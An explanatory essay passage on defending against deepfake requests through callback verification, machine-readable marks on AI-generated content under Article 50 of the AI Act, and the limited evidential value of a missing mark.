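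Verifying where a request came from doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fake. For example, an accountant might get a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the finance director and asks for an urgent payment. Relying on the accountant to spot a fake face is risky. A rule that the accountant must call the director back on a number already on file works even if the fake is perfect and the accountant suspects nothing. It works better still if the payment software won't release the money until someone has confirmed the request that way, since people tend to skip a step that has never caught anything. The rule does delay every genuine request.

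A thief who has taken over the director's phone would pass this check, so the company has to protect the phone number and any passwords or digital keys. The call also shows only that the director approved the payment, not whether a chatbot wrote the director's emails, though that usually doesn't matter for a payment.

The closest equivalent for text, pictures and sound from strangers is a mark that software can read. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. According to FEDIL, the article's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a grace period for generative systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Software can check for these marks automatically, so they should be less vulnerable to fading attention than reminders that people may be dealing with a machine.

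The absence of a mark is much less informative than its presence. Suppose half of the pictures on a website are AI-generated and 90% of those carry a readable mark. Out of 100 pictures, 55 are unmarked, and five of those, or about 9%, are AI-generated. Someone who trusts every unmarked picture will usually be right. But a scammer can choose a tool that adds no mark or try to remove it, so the 9% doesn't apply to pictures from people with a reason to deceive. As marks become common, people may start to take their absence as proof that a picture is real, much as a screener may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it added nothing.
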